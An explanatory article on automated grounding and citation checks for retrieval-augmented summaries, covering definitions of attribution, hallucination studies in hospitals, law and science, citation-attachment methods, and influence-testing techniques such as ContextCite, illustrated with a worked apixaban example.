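# Automated attribution and grounding checks for summaries written by retrieval-augmented generation

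## What grounding means and what goes wrong without it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches documents and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes from them. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Without the documents, it can draw only on its training data, which may be years old and will not include a particular patient's chart or a ministry's unpublished files. Hospitals use RAG to condense medical records, lawyers use it to answer questions from case law, and officials and analysts use it to summarize collections of reports they don't have time to read.

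The documents that the system fetches, or that a user gives it, are its sources. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe a ranking of models that the company Vectara has kept since 2023. They report that even when models are given relevant sources, they still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the sources. Such output is usually called hallucination, though writers use the word for several different faults.

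A grounding check tests whether the sources support what the model wrote. A physician with the chart open can do this by hand, but it is slow. An automated check uses a checker, which is any program that takes a statement and some source text and reports whether the text supports the statement.

### From a query to a summary

Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's treatment with blood thinners. The system has already split the patient's documents into passages and indexed each one with a label for its source document. A search component compares the request with the passages, by shared words or similar meaning, and keeps the best matches. To compare meanings, a small model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Hospital systems often also filter by date, type of visit or kind of note. The software then combines instructions, the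 chosen passages with their labels, and the request into one input. The language model generates the summary as a continuation of that input.

A model instructed to cite its sources produces each citation label the same way it produces the words around it, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Unless the system's builders add a way to check, nothing compares the statement with the passage it cites. The model can therefore write "[B]" after a statement that came from document A, or from its training rather than any of the documents.

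The model cannot use a passage that the search step left out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early hospital tool that UC San Diego Health set up with Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The tool worked only from discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. It used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which had room for 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, or roughly six thousand English words. Models now accept far longer inputs, but hospital tools still read selectively, as a 2026 case below shows. Larger systems also chain many model calls, with separate stages for extracting, grouping and drafting, and an error in one stage can carry into the next.

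### Grounded, true and cited

Text is grounded when the supplied sources support every informative statement in it, whether or not those sources are true. For example, a council report might misprint a town's population of 48,000 as 84,000. A summary that repeats the misprint is grounded but false. If the model instead writes 48,000 because it learned the correct figure in training, the summary is true but ungrounded, and a checker that has only the report should flag it as "unsupported".

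A reader can't tell this silent correction from a silent mistake, because neither can be traced to a source they could open. That is the reason to flag the number even though it is correct, but doing so may make little sense for a casual reader.

Attribution is a link from a piece of generated text to the source passage that supposedly supports it; a citation is its visible form. Grounding and citation come apart in both directions. The sentence about 84,000 people may carry no citation at all and still be grounded, since the report contains the figure. Or it may carry a citation to the report's chapter on road repairs, in which case the link works, the document is real, and a reader who follows it finds nothing about population. (Citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that their citations together support, measures how often this goes right.)

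The second mismatch is hard to spot when the cited document is on the right subject. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time", which rules out time-sensitive questions. Someone who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error.

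Hannah Rashkin and colleagues gave the most widely used definition of grounding in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They call it "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A statement *s*, read in its context at a given time, is attributable to the set of source passages *P* that the system supplies with it if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

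A rater applies this in two steps. The rater first checks whether the statement is interpretable, which means they can work out what it asserts, using the context to fill in pronouns and other missing details. "She stopped it on Thursday" fails if the context doesn't settle who stopped what. If the statement passes, the rater checks whether the source supports *all* the information in it, so one unsupported detail is enough for a fail. Rashkin and colleagues tried the procedure with human raters on four datasets covering conversational question answering, summarisation and converting tables into prose, tasks where the output should by design be attributable to a source document.

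Because the definition says "according to", a claim need only match the source, not be true, which is why 84,000 passes. The source must also be the one the system identified, so support in another document does not count. The "generic hearer" is the imprecise part of the definition, because readers differ in what they already know. A cardiologist who reads that a patient is on apixaban takes it as given that the patient's blood clots less easily, but a lay reader may need the source to say so. Support, also called entailment, is a stricter form of the same idea: a source supports a claim when a reader who accepts the source would have to accept the claim. Whoever writes the rater's instructions or the checker's prompt must still decide how much background knowledge the reader may use.

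### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Unsupported text either contradicts a source or adds something that isn't in it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports examples of both, from reviewers who compared summaries by GPT models of the GPT-4 generation with the original notes. One summary contradicted the note by giving a patient's HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements in people with dizziness, as positive when it was negative. Another contradicted the note by calling a patient a former smoker when the patient used to drink but had never smoked. The reviewers recorded additions separately. They found eleven cases of invented outpatient follow-up (one summary listed rheumatology and neurology, though neither was in the note), seven of invented advice on when to return to the emergency department, and fifteen in which the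 model filled in a redacted part of the note, in one case with the word "headache".

Contradictions and additions require different checks. For a contradiction, the checker has to find the conflicting passage, which the system can then show next to the claim for a person to compare. A claim counts as an addition only if nothing in the sources supports it, so the checker has to search all of them, and a weak search will produce false alarms. Additions may also be true, since some patients whose summaries added a headache presumably did have one.

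A single sentence can combine a real event with an invented reason. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, a model's summary included a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The metformin dose had gone up, but according to the record this was because the patient had tolerated 500 mg. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. A doctor who trusted the summary would think the disease was progressing.

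### An example record

The following invented record has three notes on one patient. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes.

- **Note A, 2 March.** Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started for atrial fibrillation.
- **Note B, 9 March.** Nosebleeds. Dose cut to 2.5 mg.
- **Note C, 14 March.** Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed.

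A RAG system produces this summary:

> The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation [A] and has had bleeding [B, C].

Every citation leads to a real note on the right subject. A checker that compares the first half with Note A, which it cites, finds the same drug, dose, frequency and reason, and passes it. The second half passes too. But the patient is not taking apixaban, and a doctor who acts on the summary may continue a full dose even though the patient bled on half that dose.

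On a strict reading of the AIS definition, Note A supports only "started on 2 March", and "takes", read in late March, already goes beyond it. A rater working quickly, or a program, will miss this sort of distinction. The wider problem is that the verdict depends on which text the checker receives. If it receives only Note A, it has no reason to object. If it receives all three notes, one supports the claim and two contradict it, so the checker needs a rule for deciding that a later note overrides an earlier one. The definition of "grounded" does not supply that rule.

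Suppose instead that the search step had fetched only Note A. The first half of the summary would then agree with everything the model received, and the error would come entirely from the search. A checker that reads the same passages as the model would miss it. The second half has a less obvious flaw, because "has had bleeding" is correct but omits that the bleeding ended the treatment.

A better summary is only slightly longer: "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, started 2 March for atrial fibrillation [A], reduced after nosebleeds [B], stopped 14 March after a gastrointestinal bleed [C]."

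### Failures in hospitals, law and government

Hospitals already use tools that write such summaries. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), by the health-technology company Yesil Science, is a digest of a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one of Epic's summarising tools across a seven-hospital health system. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, the tool had drawn on 5.8% of the notes available for the patient. The researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into single facts and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgments on 5 more. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts, or about seven of the sixty facts in an average summary.

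The reliability of the 11.79% figure depends on the detector, which agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. If they disagreed at the same rate in the large set, and always in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from just under 9% to just under 15%. Even that range is uncertain because it is based on only five summaries. Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but the measurement doesn't establish that, because a flag can equally mark a wrong date or a garbled dose. The same evaluation included a simpler test that needs no error detector. The tool summarised the same material twice, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning.

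Physicians who use such tools report much less trouble. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarised a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* of an AI tool that drafted hospital discharge notes. Across 384 discharges, physicians used the AI's text in their final note 57% of the time. Of the 100 summaries on which they gave detailed safety feedback, they rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. A quarter were missing information, 20% had factual mistakes, and only 2% had made-up content.

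Physicians reported made-up content in two summaries in a hundred, while Bodanki and colleagues' detector flagged an average of seven facts per summary. Part of this gap must come from the counting, because the detector checked every fact and the physicians reported what they noticed. Some evidence suggests that physicians miss things in fluent drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the attending physicians who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. If it affects the review of discharge notes generally, light editing is poor evidence that a draft was right.

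In law, the best-known evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which use RAG over the companies' own legal databases, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source for something the source does not support. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, though these rates are for the 2024 versions and are now out of date. The vendors had marketed the tools as free of hallucinations. A vendor can meet that claim in a narrow sense by making sure that every link opens a real case, but the case may still not support the sentence that cites it.

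In 2025 the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte reissued a report on automated penalties in Australia's welfare system, for which the government had agreed to pay about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the original contained references to works that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a judge. Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and it refunded part of the fee. It maintained that the findings stood, and they may, but a minister needs accurate references to check them.

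One of Deloitte's readers caught the problem because they knew the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how common invented references are when nobody is checking for them. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked up each title in large bibliographic databases, used a language model to filter out entries that were not academic works, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, and the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers used that share as a baseline and attributed any later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social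 sciences and law.

Projected to the end of the year, this gives an estimated 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 across the four collections. The estimate is for the collections as a whole and does not identify each fake citation. Zhao and colleagues think it is low, because they allowed for spelling and formatting errors and tested only whether the title exists. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most of the growth in invented references comes from papers that have one or two among many real ones, so an editor who checks only a few entries will usually miss them.

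*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a good argument for subtracting a baseline. Its first version reported an automated audit of 50 survey papers on language models, which found that 17.0% of their citations led to no digital object. The authors then re-audited the papers and corrected themselves. Their program had extracted the references from PDF files, where a lost space can break an identifier so that it looks invented, and a table fragment can look like a reference to a missing work.

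These reference audits all check only whether the cited work exists, which is the easiest thing to verify, so a false claim that cites a real paper would pass.

### How often recent models fail to ground cited answers

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests both. It has 950 opening questions in four domains: legal cases (many from the Stanford study), research questions, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each time the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues define groundedness more loosely than above, letting a model rely on its training as well as on documents. Nobody can look up what a model retained in training, so in practice they test the citations.

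For the three domains with citations, an LLM judge (a checker made by prompting a general language model for a verdict) does the testing. It takes up to five claims from each answer, searches the web, opens the full text of sources, PDFs included, and decides whether the reference is right and whether it supports the content. A claim that fails on either count is a hallucination. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and marks the whole answer. The rates for the two strongest models, in percent, were:

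| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search, which is retrieval over the open internet, halved the average for Opus. It helped GPT-5.2 less, and did not help it at all on legal questions.

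The breakdown for research questions is more useful to someone building a check. With search on, Opus gave a wrong reference for 7.0% of claims and unsupported content for 29.5%. In total, 29.6% of claims failed in at least one of these ways, so nearly every failing claim had unsupported content. A program that verified only the references would have caught less than a quarter of them. For GPT-5.2 with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the unsupported content to PDFs, because the models could find a paper but not open the file, and so wrote about details they couldn't access. Models also repeated their mistakes, since they read their own earlier answers as a conversation goes on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later.

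There are two reasons for caution in applying the 30% figure to a hospital or a law firm. First, the judge makes mistakes. Its verdicts on content matched the consensus of two postgraduates on 87.9% of about 120 claims, while the postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Second, the questions are deliberately hard. Half the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and the model must find its own sources, whereas a chart summariser works from one patient's notes. GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, where the answers are short and easy to look up.

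The models in the table date from late 2025, and later ones score better on their developers' own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's announcement to track the hallucination rate it published for its Astra model. The rate was 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m., by which time the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers reflect the performance of the model people can use. Even the higher figure for Astra is about a seventh of the best HalluHard result, but this doesn't show that Astra is seven times better at citing its sources, because changing the questions, the unit of counting or the judge can change the same model's rate by more than sevenfold.

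## Attaching citations and testing whether the cited passage was used

When Fan and colleagues checked research answers, most of the failing claims they found cited a real paper that did not support them. How a system attaches citations affects how often this happens and what ordinary software can guarantee before any checker runs. A builder can ask the model to cite as it writes, add citations to the finished text, have the model select quotations and write from them, or use an API that returns exact positions in the sources.

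### Citing while writing

The system labels each passage and instructs the model to put the right label after each statement. This takes one pass and a few extra tokens. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), the method's weakness is its dependence on how precisely the model follows the format in its prompt. Developers can reduce that dependence by training the model on examples of cited text, as *C²-Cite* does.

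Software can confirm that a label names a passage the system supplied, and delete the label if it doesn't. This check guarantees only that the passage was supplied, so "[A]" in the apixaban summary passes even though the patient no longer takes the drug.

Citations also tend to be coarse. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. Citations pointed to whole documents in 43% of the papers, to paragraphs in 40%, and to sentences in 12%. Citing a whole document makes no difference if it is a three-line note, but if it is a forty-page contract, the reader has to search for the relevant passage.

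### Adding citations afterwards

A separate step can add citations after the model writes its text, by looking for a passage to support each statement. Luyu Gao and colleagues built an early system that does this, RARR, in 2022, when many models could not search. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), RARR finds sources for the output of any text generator, then edits whatever the sources do not support while keeping as much of the original as it can.

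The method works with any model, including one that wasn't designed to cite sources. It can also leave a statement visibly uncited when the search finds nothing, which is useful to the reader. It requires a second round of searching and model calls. The software can guarantee that the cited passage exists and, if the second step includes a support check, that each citation has passed it.

Simply asking a model where a finished sentence came from can work badly. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that this kind of prompting scored 7.8 out of 100 on sentence-level F1, which combines the precision and recall of the citations. The paper's own method scored 47.4. It has the model write a short program that rebuilds the finished text from source sentences, and the program shows which source sentences went into the text.

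### Quotations first, and exact positions

A system can also select the passages to cite before it writes the summary. The model first copies relevant passages from the source, and a program checks that each quotation matches the source exactly. The model then writes the summary from the quotations that match and cites them. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin et al., 2024) describes a method that works in this order.

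This guarantees that every quotation is real. If the writing step receives only the quotations, it also rules out material from elsewhere in the documents, though not from the model's training. The system needs at least one extra step, and anything the selection misses is lost to the summary. If the model quotes Note A but not Note C, the summary will list the patient as taking apixaban, and every quotation in it will still pass the check.

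Some model providers offer programming interfaces that locate the cited passages. The caller sends the documents, and the response arrives in pieces, each with a document number and the start and end character positions of the cited text. For Note C, the sentence "Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed." runs from position 0 to position 48. The software copies that text from the stored document, so the model cannot misquote it. A developer can get much the same result from any model by numbering the sentences in the documents and asking the model to cite the numbers.

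Positions are only valid for one exact version of the text. If the PDF is extracted again and a double space becomes a single one, every later position is off by one. The system must therefore store the text it used, or at least a fingerprint of it, with the positions. It needs the same record to carry spans from one stage of a longer pipeline to the next.

Even an exact span may not support the claim it is cited for, so all these methods still need a checker or a person to judge whether it does. A short span gives either of them much less to read.

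### During or after: the 2025 comparison

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during generation with citing afterwards on four datasets. ALCE pairs general questions with short sources, and LongBench-Cite pairs them with long ones. REASONS contains sentences, taken from scientific papers, that need a reference, and FEVER contains short factual claims. Nearly every run used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024.

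Their two main scores compare a response's citations with the dataset's list of reference citations. "Correctness" combines precision and recall against that list, and "coverage" is the share of the list that appears in the response. Neither score measures whether the cited passages support the response, and citing a good passage that isn't on the list lowers a model's correctness score.

The headline result comes from the most elaborate methods. On ALCE, the one that cites afterwards reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, against 37% and 21% for the one that cites while writing. These methods differ in more than timing, however, because the first also runs repeated searches and verifies its citations. A fairer comparison is between the simpler versions, in which both approaches use a search step before prompting the model. Their scores, in percent, were:

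| Dataset | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Citing afterwards covered more of the reference citations on all four datasets, though only slightly more on REASONS. It was more correct only on ALCE, by two points. It was also slower on three of the four datasets, taking 10.1 seconds per item on REASONS compared with 4.1 for the other method.

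Two annotators from a university library then judged 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during generation. At least one citation was invented or pointed outside the reference collection in 37% of responses in the first group and 41% in the second.

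Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work, and citing during generation where precision matters most. They also conclude that search matters more than timing. On FEVER, adding search raised the correctness of citing during generation from 27% to 77%. One of their ALCE results does not fit this pattern, because adding search to the plainest version of citing afterwards cut correctness from 88% to 34%. The prompt for the version without search asked the model to answer and insert citations in the same response, so citing was hardly a separate step. The advantage in coverage is consistent enough to plan around, but a builder should measure the rest with their own model and documents.

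### Quotations are easier to trace than inferences

A citation can also record how a passage supports a sentence. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions from several documents. After each sentence, the models had to give the numbers of the supporting source sentences and a label for each. The label is "quotation" if the answer copies the source exactly or nearly so, "compression" if it condenses one or more source sentences, and "inference" if it states a conclusion those sentences imply.

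In the apixaban record, "apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed" is a quotation from Note C. "The patient took apixaban for less than two weeks" is an inference from the start date in Note A and the stop date in Note C, so a reader who follows only one citation will find only one of the two dates.

To train and test models on this, Wei and colleagues built a dataset of about 22,600 examples, for which GPT-4o proposed the links and human annotators checked them. They used part of it to train their own system, GenProve, starting from an open model with 8 billion parameters. An LLM judge then scored how well each model traced each kind of statement, on a scale from 0 to 5:

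| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

All three wrote good answers, scoring about 4 or above for the text itself, so readers could not have detected the weakness from the fluency of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced.

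The scores for inference probably exaggerate the problem. The judge penalised a model for omitting a label that the reference answer used, and the human raters, whose scores closely tracked the judge's, were instructed to give zero in that case. A model that found the right sentences but labelled the link "compression" would therefore score badly on inference. The prompt's one worked answer also contained no inferences, while GenProve had trained on thousands of examples that follow the dataset's conventions. Even so, GenProve scored only 1.40 out of 5. It usually found the right document (F1 of 92.4), but its F1 fell to 51.2 when the sentence and label also had to match.

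Rewarding a model for citations alone can also make its answers worse. When Wei and colleagues removed the part of the training reward that depended on the answer's content, the citation score rose from 51.2 to 60.3, but the judge's overall score fell from 3.14 to 2.71.

### A supporting passage the model did not use

A passage can support a sentence without having had any effect on it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model learned this in training and would have given the same answer without any documents. If one of the supplied documents mentions that Berlin is the capital, the model can cite it, and the citation is correct. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for finding a citation to support an answer the model already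 had.

Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Ordinary citation checks test the first two conditions. Citations that a separate step adds afterwards therefore cannot be faithful accounts of how the model wrote the text, however well they support it. Citations written during generation might be faithful, but nothing ensures that they are.

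Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere that was trained to give cited answers. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, along with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again with the altered document among the sources. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words.

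When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% when the phrase was in a document the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% when it was in one the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is too strong. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in one condition of an experiment designed to elicit such citations. A relevant document may also have contained some real support before the experimenters altered it, and the low figure for random documents suggests that a document's subject did affect whether the model cited it. Command R+ may also be unusual, because Cohere's prompt template has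 it write an answer without citations before the version with them. The experiment does establish that a model can cite a document because it contains the right words, and that a reader couldn't tell this from the citation.

### ContextCite: removing passages to measure their influence

The direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method. They distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. ContextCite does the second, as follows:

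1. Split the sources into sentences, and choose the statement in the response to explain.
2. Pick a random subset of the sentences, giving each an even chance of staying, and delete the others.
3. Give the model the reduced sources, the request and the response up to the chosen statement. Record the probability it now assigns to that statement, word for word. The model writes nothing new.
4. Repeat with other random subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 were usually enough.
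5. Convert each probability *p* to its logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
7. Read each sentence's weight as its influence on the statement.

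The penalty in step 6 is why so few runs are enough. A statement usually depends on a handful of sentences, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that LASSO can find them with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs covered 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

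With the three apixaban notes there are only eight possible subsets, so it is possible to try them all. The statement to explain is "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily", and the probabilities are invented:

| Notes supplied | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | −4.0 |
| A | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| B | 1.6% | −4.1 |
| C | 0.67% | −5.0 |
| A and B | 90.0% | 2.2 |
| A and C | 73.1% | 1.0 |
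| B and C | 0.74% | −4.9 |
| A, B and C | 71.1% | 0.9 |

Because every combination appears once, a note's weight before the penalty is the average logit with the note minus the average logit without it. For Note A, the averages are 1.525 and −4.5, so its weight is 6.025. The same calculation gives 0.025 for Note B and −1.025 for Note C. With the penalty setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, LASSO moves each weight toward zero by up to 0.04. The final weights are about 6.0 for Note A, exactly 0 for Note B and about −1.0 for Note C.

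So the statement came from Note A, which multiplies its odds by about 400. Note B had no measurable effect, which means the model did not account for the dose cut. Note C reduced the odds by almost two thirds, but the model still wrote the statement. A negative weight can help a reviewer choose which note to open next, but it is only a hint, because a passage can make a sentence less likely for harmless reasons, such as offering a better way to phrase it.

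Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on two small 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which summarised news articles and answered questions. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of the model's statement more than deleting those picked by other methods. One of the other methods used the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each word draws on the others. It did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi.

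ContextCite also describes cases where its method breaks down. The most awkward for medical records is repeated information, because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. If a discharge letter repeats Note A, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one passage at a time would score both at zero. ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both, but it splits the influence between them, and its linear model no longer predicts the probabilities well. A user can detect this by holding out a few subsets and comparing the linear model's predictions with the actual probabilities.

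A statement that follows from an earlier one may also get no source. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can infer the age from the sentence it has just written. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain, for instance when the deleted sentence named the person "he" refers to.

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can go in parallel and the same runs serve every statement in the response. It also needs the model's probability for a given piece of text, which open models provide and many commercial interfaces do not. Using a smaller model as a stand-in saves money, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the results match the original model less closely. ContextCite is therefore too expensive for most teams to run on every summary, but they can use it to investigate a sample.

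Measuring influence can also help check whether a source supports an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences from the source and asked whether its own earlier answer followed from them. Its judgments predicted which answers were right better than when it was shown the whole source. But this method would be dangerous for the apixaban summary, because selecting the highest weights would keep Note A and could discard Note C, which exposes the error.

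### Rerunning the question on the cited spans

Another test takes less compute and needs no probabilities. It gives the model only the spans it cited, asks the same question again, and compares the answers. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) call a set of spans "verifiable" if the model gives the same answer from those spans as from the full text, or an equivalent one. They work with journalists who search police files, which can run to dozens of pages, for the names of officers who used force. If the cited lines do not reproduce the name, someone has to read the whole file.

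The researchers first tested whether a model could name its own sources. For five sets of 500 questions, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical research, they numbered the sentences of each document and asked the model which ones had contributed to its answer. The sentences it named failed to reproduce the answer in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper summarises the failure rate as roughly half, which is true only of Gemini 2 Flash, and all three models are now old.

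Lin and colleagues then built a program, BLIP, that searches for a set of sentences that does pass. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds blocks until they produce the original answer. It then deletes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. The remaining sentences made up 3% to 11% of the original text, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the question. BLIP's spans reproduce the answer every time only because the program keeps searching until they do.

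A good citation can fail the rerun test because the cited passage lacks context that a person would supply without thinking. In a small user study, readers of Amazon's financial report understood "we employed 29,239 people" without help, while the model also needed an earlier sentence that named the company.

An answer can also pass this test when the cited passage does not support it. A model asked when a paper appeared may find the right year in the paper's reference list, attached to some other work. A model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 will give the same answer if it sees only the "3". A model that knows the answer from training may give it whatever passage it sees, so it is worth running the question once more with no passage. If the answer is still the same, getting that answer with the cited passage does not show whether the model used it.

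The apixaban summary passes easily. A model given Note A and asked what dose the patient takes will again answer 5 mg twice daily. A program that also searches for the smallest set of spans that gives this answer will discard Notes B and C, because the answer does not need them. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not apply when the original answer is wrong. A short list of evidence saves reading time, but a program that selects evidence for reproducing an answer will tend to leave out evidence against it.

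### Asking for what the sources leave out

Another test needs only questions and documents. The tester asks for information that the documents don't contain, and the system should respond that it isn't there. Any answer with a citation is then a failure, and no checker has to judge whether the cited passage supports it.

Questions that the record doesn't answer can expose two different faults, depending on whether the model could have learned the answer in training. The apixaban record does not give the patient's weight, and no model could have learned it in training, so any figure is invented. The record also doesn't give the usual dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation, but a model will have learned that in training. If it gives the usual dose and cites Note A, it has added a citation to an answer that came from its training, which is the behaviour Wallat and colleagues were looking for.

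The tester can make such questions from ordinary ones by deleting the passage that holds the answer and asking again. The two tests then differ only in whether the documents contain the evidence. Editing the passage instead of deleting it is also useful. If an edited copy of Note A gives the dose as 4 mg, a model that uses the note will write 4 mg, while one that relies on its training will write 5 mg.

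A few precautions matter:

- The answer must really be missing. In a long record it may turn up in a scanned letter or under another name, so someone has to search for it before the test.
- The test needs answerable questions too. A model that always replies "not stated" would otherwise get full marks.
- A clean result on a small test says little. If a model passes all 60 planted questions, its true failure rate could still be about 5%.

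The headings in a summary template act as questions of this kind. A heading such as "Follow-up" can lead the model to write something under it even when the notes contain no plan, and invented follow-up was among the faults in the emergency department summaries. Running the template on records with known gaps is probably the most realistic version of the test.

### When support is enough

A doctor reading one summary needs to know whether the record supports it. If Note C supports "apixaban stopped 14 March", it doesn't matter to the patient whether the model read the note or a later step found it. People also look up references for things they already know, which is fine if the reference is good. A team whose readers check each statement can therefore add citations after the model writes the summary. It should spend its money on finding all the relevant passages and judging whether they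 support the statements before it pays to test whether those passages influenced the model.

Wallat and colleagues argue that this is not enough in law and medicine, because the documents are complex and a check of support can be wrong. That is a fair reason to want a second kind of evidence, but such evidence is a weak substitute for a better check. In the worked example, Note A had a very large influence on the statement, and the statement was still wrong.

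Whether the model used the cited passage matters more when someone wants to predict how the system will behave on the next document. A model that writes the usual dose from memory and then finds a matching note will appear accurate on typical patients but fail on unusual ones, for whom the record matters most. The same problem arises with a legal tool after a court overturns a precedent, or in a benefits office after its rules change. Testers can detect it by deleting, editing or withholding passages, but not from support scores on old cases.

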